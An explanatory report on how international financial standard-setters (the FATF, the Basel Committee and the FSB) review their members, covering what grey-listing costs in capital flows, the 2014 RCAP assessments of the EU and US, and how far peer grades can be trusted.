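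Banks have their own reasons to go further. To pay in a foreign currency, a bank usually needs an account at a correspondent bank, a larger bank abroad that handles payments for it. The correspondent answers to its own regulator for those payments. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. A correspondent that earns little from a small foreign bank may decide that the business isn't worth the extra checks or the risk of a fine.

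National law connects the list to those decisions. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on the day of the October 2026 update, the US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, told American banks to consider the changes when reviewing their policies. The National Law Review adds that the binding requirements come from US law, which already obliges banks to weigh a foreign bank's home country when they assess its account. The European Union goes further by requiring its banks to apply stricter checks to countries on an EU list that largely follows the FATF's two lists. The FATF's request for moderation therefore has limited effect on banks in Europe.

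Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this "market enforcement". In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, she argued that an international body can change national policy by giving markets information about risk, if markets consider the body a credible judge and the countries it judges compete for the markets' money. She found that listing led banks to move money away from the listed countries, and that more countries then passed laws against terrorist financing. Passing a law is easier than using it, so this is better evidence that listing improves technical compliance than that it reduces crime.

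### How much money does a listing cost?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, made the best-known estimate. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing, of which 42 had been on the list at some point. In simplified form, their model is:

inflow = α × listed + β × controls + country constant + error

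The inflow is foreign money entering the country in a quarter, as a share of that quarter's GDP. "Listed" is 1 around the time of listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect of the listing. The controls are other things that move capital, such as American interest rates, nervousness in world markets and the country's own growth. Dozens of controls are plausible, and previous researchers had disagreed about which to include. Kida and Paetzold selected them with the lasso, a machine learning method that penalises complexity, so variables that add little to the prediction drop out.

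They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is $1.9 billion less in a quarter. In separate estimates for each kind of inflow, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6%.

In the data, money began to leave listed countries a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because local investors expected it. Inflows also recovered after the first shock, so the average fall is a poor guide to the long-term cost. The listing may not have caused all of the fall, because weak institutions both put a country on the list and deter investors. The country constant accounts for weaknesses that never change, but not for a deterioration shortly before the listing.

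Earlier research had found less. Kida and Paetzold review studies by Kudrle, Balakina and colleagues, Collin and colleagues, and Morse. The table lists these alongside Kida and Paetzold's own study and a newer Inter-American Development Bank working paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026).

| Study | Data | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
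| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Bank flows of 126 countries, 29 of them listed, 2000–2015 | No effect on inflows; outflows up about 23% a year |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly counts of cross-border payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments into listed countries; no consistent effect on payments out |
| Morse (2019) | Bank inflows of 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Down by 15–16% |
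| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | All capital inflows of 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some describe a change in the flow itself and others a share of the whole economy. But Kida and Paetzold use the same unit as Lagarda and Verastegui, whose newer estimate is between a sixth and a third as large. In the $100 billion economy, that would be roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter.

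That gap exists partly because the two pairs asked different questions. Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to separate the effect of the official announcement from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. They compared flows just before and just after publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their figures therefore probably underestimate the total loss, while Kida and Paetzold's may overestimate it because they may include the effect of bad news that would have driven money away anyway. Listing fairly clearly reduces inflows, but the size of the loss is much less certain, and the evidence on outflows is inconsistent.

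The damage also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slower to reopen relationships than to close them. They note that their results concern money moving through banks and don't show whether money laundering fell. Some of the missing money may take another route. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows around the time of listing, though not enough to account for the fall in recorded flows.

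### Does the list fall on the wrong countries?

None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list after October 2026 is a FATF member. Six of them (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) are on the United Nations' list of least developed countries. Critics say the FATF is a club of rich and large states that writes the rules and punishes outsiders. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance at real economic cost. They also cite De Koker and colleagues, who found that listed countries received less aid and lending from development banks.

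FATF members can be listed too. Türkiye was on the list until June 2024 (Financial Institutions News, 2024) and South Africa until October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). The non-members listed are not all poor. Monaco was on the list for over two years, and Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are still on it.

Poor countries also get far worse grades. In October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had been rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. If the grades are roughly right, a list based on them will contain many poor countries without anyone intending it.

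A better objection is that the old triggers counted failures with little regard for how much each one mattered to the rest of the world. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States received the lowest grades for both technical compliance (non-compliant) and effectiveness on knowing who owns companies. Anonymous American companies were useful to criminals everywhere. But the country did well on most other outcomes, so it came nowhere near the threshold. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. A new evaluation of the United States, which the plenary adopted in October 2026 and planned to publish in December, will show how the FATF treats the exemption.

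The FATF has changed its rules in response. In the new round it gives priority for possible listing to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will list one of the least developed countries only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and only after giving it two years to improve. In October 2026 the plenary also agreed to tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

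It is too early to tell whether this has made the list fairer, because all four countries that joined it in 2026 did so based on evaluations from 2024, under the old method. The first real test will come when a large member gets bad results in the new round and the other members have to decide whether to list it.

### What market enforcement depends on

The FATF relies on others to punish countries with bad grades, and banks will do so only if a country's grade affects their own risks. A correspondent bank cares about weak controls in another country because its own regulator may fine it for the consequences. Without fines like HSBC's, the grey list would interest only specialists.

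Market pressure also works only if a country has foreign finance to lose. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. Haiti and South Sudan attract little foreign finance. International sanctions had already cut Iran and North Korea off from most Western banks, so a threat from the FATF adds little, and Iran has still not made the changes to its terrorist financing laws that the FATF wants. At the other extreme, no large bank could stop dealing with the United States, whatever grade the country received. The pressure works best on economies between these extremes, which depend on foreign banks that could manage without their business.

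Listing can be slow to work even in trade-dependent economies like Vietnam, where it should hurt. Vietnam has been on the grey list since June 2023, yet in 2024, its first full year on the list, it took in a record amount of foreign direct investment, around $25 billion, as manufacturers moved production there from China. Its action plan is overdue, and in October 2026 the FATF gave it until February 2027 to show tangible improvement.

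## How do the Basel Committee and the FSB check members they cannot punish?

The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publish reviews of their own members, but neither has anything like the FATF's grey list, and banks need not react to a poor grade. The reviews work only if regulators dislike public criticism from their counterparts in other countries.

### From Basel to national law

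The central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee often cannot change the law on their own. They set a date by which every member should have a standard in force, and the Basel Committee (2025) says in its press releases that it relies on its members' commitments.

In the EU, the European Parliament and the national governments amend and pass a law that applies to every bank, about 8,000 of them in 2014. Many are small local lenders, so lawmakers have reasons largely unrelated to global banks for softening the text. In the United States, three federal agencies write the rules within limits that Congress sets, and in 2014 they applied the most complex parts to only 15 large banks. Neither the European Parliament nor Congress is a member of the Committee.

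### How an RCAP review works

In 2012 the Basel Committee set up RCAP, a programme for comparing national rules with the agreed text. The Committee also uses it to track which standards each member has adopted, based on members' own reports. The jurisdictions it covers hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*.

The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps of an assessment, which takes about a year. The member first assesses its own rules against the Basel text. The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat recruits experts from other member agencies, typically six for reviews of the newest capital rules.

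Two assessors cover each topic. One compares the rules line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant, and the other removes differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The team raises the remaining differences, called "deviations", with the national regulators.

The assessors then judge whether each deviation is material, mostly by its effect on the capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with safer ones counting for less). The sample of banks they use should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks the standard covers. If there are no usable figures, the assessors rely on judgement. They also consider whether a deviation that is not material today could become so within three years.

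The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant. They depend on whether the combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition is nil, limited, significant or severe. Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee changed the name to make the order of the grades clearer, although the new name also sounds milder. A country gets no credit for rules stricter than the standard.

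The full Committee approves the report by consensus, without the assessed member taking part in the decision, and publishes it with that member's reply. The member can correct its rules and have the changes counted until a cut-off date about three months before publication. This gives a regulator a deadline and an argument to use at home, and it may be the most useful part of the process.

RCAP assessors do not check whether banks follow the rules or how well supervisors enforce them, so their reviews have no equivalent of the FATF's effectiveness score. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision in a separate programme.

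### The European Union and the United States in 2014

The Committee published its reviews of the EU and US capital rules together in December 2014. Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* reported that the EU's overall grade was the lowest any member had received up to then.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
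| Parts graded compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Parts graded largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Parts graded materially non-compliant | 1 (banks' own credit risk models) | 2 (securitisation; standard method for market risk) |
| Parts graded non-compliant | 1 (counterparty credit risk) | 0 |

A Canadian supervisor led the EU review, with experts from six other jurisdictions. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU describes three main departures:

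- Derivatives lose value when the other party's credit weakens, even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires capital against this risk, known as credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. EU law exempted trades with pension funds, many governments and many non-financial companies.
- EU banks could multiply the capital required for loans to small and medium-sized firms by 0.7619. This is 8 divided by 10.5, and Basel III had raised the total requirement, including a new buffer, from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets. The factor therefore cancelled the increase for these loans.
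- Banks that used their own models for other loans could permanently leave government debt out of them. Much of that debt then needed no capital at all.

The assessors depended on an EU agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), to calculate how much each departure raised banks' capital ratios. To keep the banks anonymous, the EBA gave the assessors only summary figures, whose quality they "accepted in good faith".

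A Swiss supervisor led the US review. After the financial crisis, Congress had barred bank regulators from relying on credit ratings, but the Basel rules on securitisation (pooled and repackaged debt) used them. The US agencies substituted a formula that they said was stricter on average, but the assessors found that it produced materially lower requirements for some large banks. The agencies had also kept a temporary rule on securitisations held for trading after it should have expired.

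Timing also helped the United States get its better grade. The agencies proposed changes to their rules on credit risk models on 18 November 2014, and the Committee extended the cut-off date to the end of that month. According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States, the team would otherwise have graded that part more severely. Under the 2025 handbook only final rules count, so a proposal would no longer help.

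### What changed afterwards

The US agencies adopted their proposed changes in 2015. They had also promised to reconsider their market risk rules once the Committee finished rewriting its own. The Committee published its revised text in January 2019, but the United States still had not adopted it in the spring of 2026.

The EU used a similar argument about derivatives. It accepted that the CVA exemption was a material deviation from the Basel standard but saw little reason to change the law while the Committee was revising that standard. The Committee finished the revision in 2020, and the exemption remains. In November 2025 the EBA (2025) was still reviewing how national supervisors monitor the risks from exempt trades.

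Lawmakers made the discount for smaller firms more generous. In 2020 the EU extended a weaker version of it to larger loans, and it kept the discount when it adopted the final Basel III rules, as Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* notes. The credit rating agency Fitch had warned that the EU could struggle to comply fully with the Basel rules, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Correcting all the major faults would require changes to EU law, which supervisors cannot make.

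The wider record looks better. The trade article *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that members had dealt with most of the 98 flaws reviewers had found in national rules, 32 of them material, though some members were slow. But counting flaws gives a paragraph missing from a national rule the same weight as an exemption that affects banks across Europe.

### What happens when banks assess the same portfolio

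Basel rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Two banks can therefore follow the same rule and get different answers. To measure these differences, the Committee asked banks to calculate capital for identical hypothetical portfolios and published the results in 2013.

In the test of credit risk, 32 banks assessed the same governments, banks and large companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee calculated that, for a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences would move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction at the extremes, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point. With the same loans and the same capital of 10, a bank would report a ratio of 12% if its model produced risk-weighted assets of 83,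 and 8% if it produced 125.

The spread was wider for trading. Fifteen banks calculated the capital they would need for the same diversified set of positions and got answers from about EUR 13 million to EUR 34 million. Roughly a quarter of the variation arose because supervisors set different multipliers for the banks they oversaw.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary lending. Large companies and governments rarely default, so banks have little data for estimating losses on loans to them. The Committee also compared the actual risk weights of about 100 banks and attributed up to three-quarters of the differences to how risky the banks' assets were. A good deal of the variation still depends on how banks and their supervisors choose to measure risk.

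Reviewing only the rules would miss nearly all of this. In 2014, less than two years after the trading test, both the EU and the United States were graded compliant on models for market risk. The grade was correct as a judgment of their rules, because both had copied in the Basel requirements, but those requirements allowed banks to reach very different results.

The Committee responded by changing the standard. The final part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017, bars banks from using their own models for some types of risk. It also prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank has to use 72.5.

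### How the FSB checks its members

The FSB covers more of the financial system than the Basel Committee does, and it gives no overall grades. Its members commit to undergo peer reviews, which take two forms.

An FSB country review looks at one or two topics in a single country, often following up on an earlier assessment by the IMF and the World Bank. Officials from other members send questionnaires, talk to the authorities and draft recommendations. The FSB's members discuss the draft and publish it. In February 2024, 11 months after Credit Suisse collapsed, the FSB published a review of how Switzerland deals with banks that are too big to fail. The reviewers recommended more staff and stronger powers for the Swiss supervisor. The Basel Committee had graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013, and Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements until the end, but neither fact showed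 whether the supervisor could act in time.

A thematic review compares all members on one subject. The first, in 2010, was about bankers' pay. In October 2025 the FSB reported significant gaps in how members regulate crypto-assets. Thematic reviews rely heavily on members' questionnaire answers, so they are better at showing which countries lack a rule than which countries have one but fail to enforce it.

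The FSB also reports regularly to the G20 on each member's progress in carrying out the reforms agreed after the 2008 crisis, and publishes the results country by country. Much of this reporting draws on other bodies' work, including RCAP for bank capital. In 2025 the FSB reviewed this monitoring as a whole. It found in the interim that reform had slowed and implementation remained uneven, and it planned to continue the work in 2026. The final Basel III rules are one example of how delay in one country leads to delay in others.

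### Where the final Basel III rules stand

Members agreed to apply the final rules from January 2022, then postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic. In August 2026 the Basel Committee reported that all but a few members had announced that banks must apply the rules by April 2027.

Most of the rules have applied in the EU since January 2025. The European Commission has twice postponed the part on market risk, most recently to January 2027, so that European banks would not face it long before American ones.

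The United Kingdom plans to apply Basel 3.1 from January 2027, a year later than it had intended. JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* reports that the British authorities wanted more clarity about American plans. Grant Thornton's *Basel 3.1 PRA clarifies a standardised approach to credit risk* explains that Britain is dropping the EU's discount on lending to smaller firms from its minimum requirements. But Britain will adjust the extra capital that supervisors set for each bank, so that total requirements for this lending do not rise because of the change. This extra capital is on top of the Basel minimum, so the adjustment breaks no agreement, and the new RCAP reviews do not grade it.

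US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by 16%. Banks campaigned against it, and the regulators never adopted it. They have since issued new proposals, which were still under consultation on 1 May 2026, according to Regulation Asia's *Prudential Risk*. Regulators in Asia and the Pacific worried that national rules would diverge. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* finds that the new proposals restrict banks' own credit models more than the EU or Britain does, but may require less capital for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems.

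### How much can reputation do?

Public criticism from peers seems to work best on faults that regulators can correct themselves. The US agencies rewrote their rules on credit models during a review, and members have fixed most of the flaws that assessors found. Criticism has done much less to change choices that legislatures made deliberately. The EU's two best-known departures from the Basel standards have survived more than a decade of it. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued in 2014 that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest, but European lawmakers were more concerned about credit for smaller firms.

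Investors had little reason to punish the EU either. In its reply to the review, the EU pointed out that every bank in the sample would still be well capitalised after correcting for differences in how capital was defined. Rules can get a poor grade even when the banks are strong, which is also why American banks dislike RCAP. *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (Carney 2025), written for the American Bankers Association, a lobby group, argues that reviewers should give credit for outcomes instead of checking boxes.

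He has a point, since stricter American rules in one area earn no credit against weaker ones in another. But judging outcomes would require detailed data on individual banks, which the EU did not give its assessors in 2014. It would also make the grades easier to dispute, because assessors would have to decide how much extra capital in one place makes up for a gap in another.

When a large member delays, the others have a reason to wait. Britain and the EU both postponed rules they had already prepared because they did not want to put their banks at a disadvantage to American ones. A critical report can do little about this, since a regulator that goes ahead alone has to answer to its own banks and finance ministry.

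The Basel Committee has at least made delay visible. Its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* lists the first reports of the new round, which cover a simpler limit on banks' borrowing, for late 2026, and those on the United States and the EU for the second quarter of 2027. The Committee will grade any member non-compliant by default if it has not published all of its final capital rules by 1 January 2028. It will remove that grade once the rules are published, even if they depart from the standard, and only then start assessing their content.

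## How far can grades given by peers be trusted?

Researchers usually judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. A peer review grade is reliable if another team of assessors would have given the country the same grade. It is valid if countries with better grades do better at what the standard is for, which in the FATF's case is keeping criminal and terrorist money out of the financial system. A grade can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten teams might all agree that a country has an excellent law while criminals go on laundering money there because nobody enforces it.

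Most of the research concerns the FATF, whose grades can cost a country money.

### Would another team give the same grade?

The FATF and its regional partners send one team to each country in a round, so nobody can compare two independent sets of grades for the same country. The Basel Committee made this kind of comparison among banks by asking them to calculate capital for identical portfolios. The FATF could do something similar cheaply because its assessors already have to take a one-week course, which includes a mock evaluation, according to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Strategy on Anti-Money Laundering* (2019). If the organisers published the spread of grades that trainees gave in the same mock evaluation, outsiders would know roughly how much a grade depends on who gives it.

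The indirect evidence is mixed. *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2006), a review for the IMF's executive directors, covered reports by the FATF and its regional bodies and rated a large majority of them as high or medium quality on their main components. But quality varied widely between bodies and even between reports by the same body, and the reviewers found more problems with the grades than with the other parts of the reports. In 2018, IMF staff thought quality and consistency were improving but still a challenge.

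The most detailed outside study, *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014), examined the round of evaluations that ran from 2003 to 2012. The researchers interviewed staff at the IMF and the FATF, read four IMF-led evaluations closely, and visited Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius. The IMF gave them access and checked the text for confidential information, but did not pay for the work.

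Many assessors evaluated one country and never did it again. By one informal account, this was true of 80% of assessors. IMF staff and officials in the evaluated countries said that these one-time assessors often did less than their share of the work and were less consistent. This is hard to avoid in peer review because the assessors have other jobs to go back to.

Even experienced assessors told the researchers that comparisons between countries were often illusory. For example, some governments tell banks to report any suspicious transaction, while others expect them to look into it first, so the number of reports depends on the rule as well as on the amount of crime. Dutch and German officials could reasonably object when assessors compared their figures with Britain's. The researchers found that the IMF's evaluations had in effect treated the average as best practice.

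Grades given by IMF and World Bank staff offer only a limited check on grades given by peers. These staff evaluate several countries and don't work for a government that will itself be evaluated. But the IMF had led only four of the 55 evaluations published by September 2018, those of Italy, Canada, Mexico and Colombia. It mainly chooses countries with important financial sectors or high risks, so any difference in average grades might come from the choice of countries. Its drafts also go through the same FATF review as everyone else's.

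The limited evidence doesn't suggest that professional staff solve the problem. The weaknesses in data and sampling that Halliday and colleagues found were in the IMF's own evaluations. World Bank staff accepted in a reply, *Assessing the Assessors*, that several of the criticisms also applied to evaluations they had led. They complained that the study overlooked reforms under way since 2010, which is only partly fair, since it discusses the new methodology of 2013 at length. The IMF has since led fewer evaluations, because each now takes 12 to 14 months instead of about eight, and its staff spend more time reviewing other bodies' drafts.

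### Do better grades mean less money laundering?

Researchers cannot test whether the grades are valid because they have no independent measure of money laundering. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argue that there are no credible estimates of the amount laundered, either worldwide or in individual countries, or of most of the harms that the rules should prevent. Nobody can therefore use a fall in either to test whether the rules succeed. (AML/CTF stands for anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing.) When the IMF surveyed 48 of its members, including many rich ones, only 21% had an estimate of total criminal proceeds and 31% had figures on the number of suspected laundering cases.

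Littrell and O'Brien (2019), two staff members of the Central Bank of The Bahamas, compared the FATF's grades with other ratings in *Comparing Sovereign Debt Rating Consistency with Sovereign AML Rating Accuracy*. They took the 75 jurisdictions that had been through the previous round by mid-2019, gave 0 points for each top grade, 1 for the second, 4 for the third and 9 for the lowest, and ranked countries by the total. For effectiveness, the total can run from 0 to 99. Latvia's 2018 grades (one substantial, eight moderate, two low) would come to 51, and its latest grades to 9.

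Littrell and O'Brien then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put countries in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because several commercial risk indices include FATF grades, they also recalculated those indices without the FATF and State Department data. The Basel AML Index in the table comes from the Basel Institute on Governance, which is unrelated to the Basel Committee.

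| Lists compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Moody's and S&P ratings of government debt | 0.98 |
| FATF grades for laws and for effectiveness | 0.62 |
| FATF effectiveness and Refinitiv's country risk ranking, recalculated | 0.44 |
| FATF effectiveness and the Basel AML Index, recalculated | −0.04 |
| FATF effectiveness and the US State Department's list of money laundering concerns | −0.27 |

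The debt ratings agree with each other, and investors can also check them against defaults, which are more common among governments and cities with low ratings. Nobody has an equivalent check for money laundering. The negative figure in the last row looks worst for the FATF, because 51% of the countries in the better half of its effectiveness ranking were on the American list, compared with 36% of those in the worse half.

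That result is weaker than it looks, because the State Department's list is about the risk that a country poses to the United States and does not claim to rate countries' controls. A large financial centre with good controls may still handle more dirty money than a small country with poor ones. The low correlations show that the ratings measure different things, but not which of them is wrong. The authors also had an interest in the answer, because the Bahamas was on the grey list when they wrote.

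The United States came second of the 75 on effectiveness, and Britain also ranked near the top. Both countries register thousands of money laundering prosecutions and confiscations a year. Littrell and O'Brien remark that a lawyer might see success in such numbers, whereas an economist would see countries "awash in dirty money".

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, turned this objection into a general critique. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), he assessed the FATF's method and recent evaluations against research on how to judge public policy, which separates outputs, such as prosecutions, from outcomes, such as less crime. He concluded that the FATF labels outputs and activities as outcomes. In a second article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, he used the share of criminal money that authorities intercept as a rough outcome measure and called the present system "almost completely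 ineffective" at disrupting crime. He acknowledged that some of the data were poorly substantiated. A low interception rate also can't show how much crime the rules deter.

A few researchers have avoided the missing data by testing behaviour directly. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, to see which would sell an anonymous one. FATF rules require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in the United States. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States poor grades on company ownership, which agrees with the experiment, but a total of all the grades put the country near the top. For a bank or investor concerned about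 one weakness, the grade for it is therefore a better guide than the total.

### The FATF's own findings

In April 2022 the FATF reported that the share of countries with satisfactory laws had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). The two figures come from evaluation rounds that used different versions of the rules, so the rise is approximate. The FATF found much less progress in practice, especially in prosecuting large cross-border cases and preventing the misuse of anonymous companies.

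Countries received their worst grades for prevention. According to the software company Napier AI's summary of the report, 97% of countries were rated low or moderate at preventing laundering. Only 17% of supervisors of financial firms effectively concentrated on the greatest risks, as did only 3% of those that oversee estate agents, lawyers and similar businesses.

Pol's explanation, in an interview for ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, is that governments come to treat "getting the FATF tick" as the goal and hesitate to try policies that might work better but earn a worse grade. The figures fit his account, but they also fit a simpler one, that a police force may need ten years to learn to use a law that a parliament can pass in one.

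The FATF used the report to redesign the current round. Besides the shorter cycle, A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness* lists more attention to major risks and follow-up based on results. The shorter cycle should help most with reliability over time, because a ten-year-old grade may describe a system that no longer exists, but none of the changes adds the missing outcome measure.

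A change in the grading method will make progress harder to see. The old method graded supervisors separately from the precautions that banks and other firms took, while the new one gives a combined grade for each sector, financial and non-financial. No future figure will therefore be exactly comparable with the 97%. *I Know it When I See it*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, asks whether the new approach will improve supervision in Britain.

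### Where bias gets in

Assessors may worry that if they grade another country harshly, its officials will be harsh when they assess the assessors' own country. This fear seems to have limits, since peers rated nearly every country poorly on prevention. But leniency could still affect close calls between two grades, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

The IMF describes two safeguards against favouritism that the FATF has had since 2014. First, three or four outside reviewers read an early draft, and every delegation receives their comments along with the assessors' answers. Second, after the plenary adopts a report, delegations across the whole network can check it again. If two or more raise the same issue, the report no longer counts as adopted and the FATF discusses it again. These checks make favouritism harder to hide, but the outside reviewers normally have the same training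 as the assessors, so they may share the assessors' blind spots.

In plenary bargaining, the pressure on grades comes from governments rather than from the assessment team. Several assessors told Halliday and colleagues that "political" concerns had sometimes overridden their professional judgement on grades. A government just short of the threshold for the grey list has a strong reason to contest a single grade. The FATF now limits the discussion to five to seven key issues, which delegations can read beforehand.

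Assessors are not neutral about a plenary's decision to overrule them, and some of those decisions may have been right. Delegates have seen dozens of reports and can spot a team whose grades are out of line with the others, which makes grades more consistent. If the FATF published the grades that assessors proposed next to the final ones, outsiders could tell whether a change was a correction or the result of bargaining, but its discussions are confidential.

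The most serious weakness is probably that assessors rely on what the country supplies. In the evaluations that Halliday and colleagues studied, government officials largely chose which bankers and other private witnesses the assessors met, and the assessors had no systematic way of using press investigations or academic research. A country's assessment of its own risks is now a central document. But most governments write one just before an evaluation, and there is little evidence that it affects their policy, according to a Corporate Compliance Insights article on a study by Joras Ferwerda and Peter Reuter.

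The safeguards here are weaker. Assessors hear from other governments, and the methodology tells them to consider credible outside sources. The researchers suggested that assessors could also choose whom to interview, concentrating on the riskiest institutions, or try to open a bank account without the required documents. Such tests would be cheap, but a government that invites its peers to read its laws may not want them to expose failures at its banks.

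### Cyprus and Estonia

Cyprus is an example of what evaluators can miss when they rely on interviews. MONEYVAL adopted a report on the country in 2011. In March 2013 the country's two largest banks failed, and euro area governments had to lend it money. Halliday and colleagues write that reports linked money laundering to the crisis and that evaluations had not revealed the size of a problem that was apparently an open secret. Their source for this is a confidential document, so other researchers cannot check how much the evaluators should have known.

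The lenders then required a check on the banks as a condition of their help, and used two methods at almost the same time. MONEYVAL's experts interviewed bankers and supervisors, and found the banks generally committed to checking their customers, though exposed to some risky combinations of business. The accountants Deloitte examined customer files at six banks, and these did not bear out the sound procedures that bankers could describe. The files contained unreliable information about who owned client companies, and showed transactions that looked suspicious but had not been reported.

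MONEYVAL's poor grades for Latvia in 2018 were consistent with the collapse of the bank ABLV, but hindsight may have influenced them, since the team finished its report after the US Treasury had acted against the bank.

A good technical grade is strong evidence that the required law was in force at the time of the visit, because anyone can read the law. A good effectiveness grade is evidence that officials from other countries saw the government's best material and found it convincing. That has some value, since those officials know which questions are awkward. But a good effectiveness grade is not evidence that little money is being laundered or that any particular bank is sound.

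Danske Bank's branch in Estonia is an extreme example of the gap. MONEYVAL completed an evaluation of Estonia in 2014, while the branch was still moving money for thousands of foreign customers. An employee had warned the bank's managers in December 2013, and Estonian supervisors inspected the branch in 2014 and found serious violations in its files. In 2018 lawyers working for the bank estimated that those customers had made about EUR 200 billion in payments between 2007 and 2015, and considered a large part of them suspicious. MONEYVAL's evaluators depended on what the Estonian authorities had already discovered.

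## What do the BIS and the OECD give the bodies they host, and what do they gain?

Officials who review other countries stay on their own agencies' payrolls, but the secretariats that support them need an employer, offices and computers. All four network bodies get these from a host. The BIS, the Basel-based bank for central banks, houses the FSB and the Basel Committee. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries, houses the FATF, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in Geneva houses the IPCC. The FSB's arrangement is the easiest to study because the FSB publishes its accounts and founding articles.

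### What the FSB gets from the BIS

The FSB began as a forum based at the BIS, and it has stayed there. Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank, proposed a permanent "round table" on the international financial system to the G7 finance ministers in February 1999, which led to the forum, according to the Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (2013). When the members turned the FSB into an association in January 2013, the FSB (2013) said the change would bring greater financial autonomy. On the day the members adopted its articles, the FSB also signed an agreement under which the BIS pays nearly all of the FSB's costs.

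The BIS paid CHF 14.9 million of the CHF 15.2 million that the FSB spent in the year to March 2026. The remaining CHF 0.3 million was the value of staff lent by the International Monetary Fund and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. The FSB spent CHF 11.4 million on salaries and allowances, 1.8 million on pension charges and 0.6 million on staff travel. Its total spending was about CHF 400,000 for each of its 38 staff.

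The BIS pays the FSB's bills, and the FSB records the payments as contributions. Because the FSB never holds this money, its accounts list a year's costs but have no balance sheet. Most FSB staff come from member authorities and sign contracts with the BIS. A few are on loan and stay employed by their home institutions.

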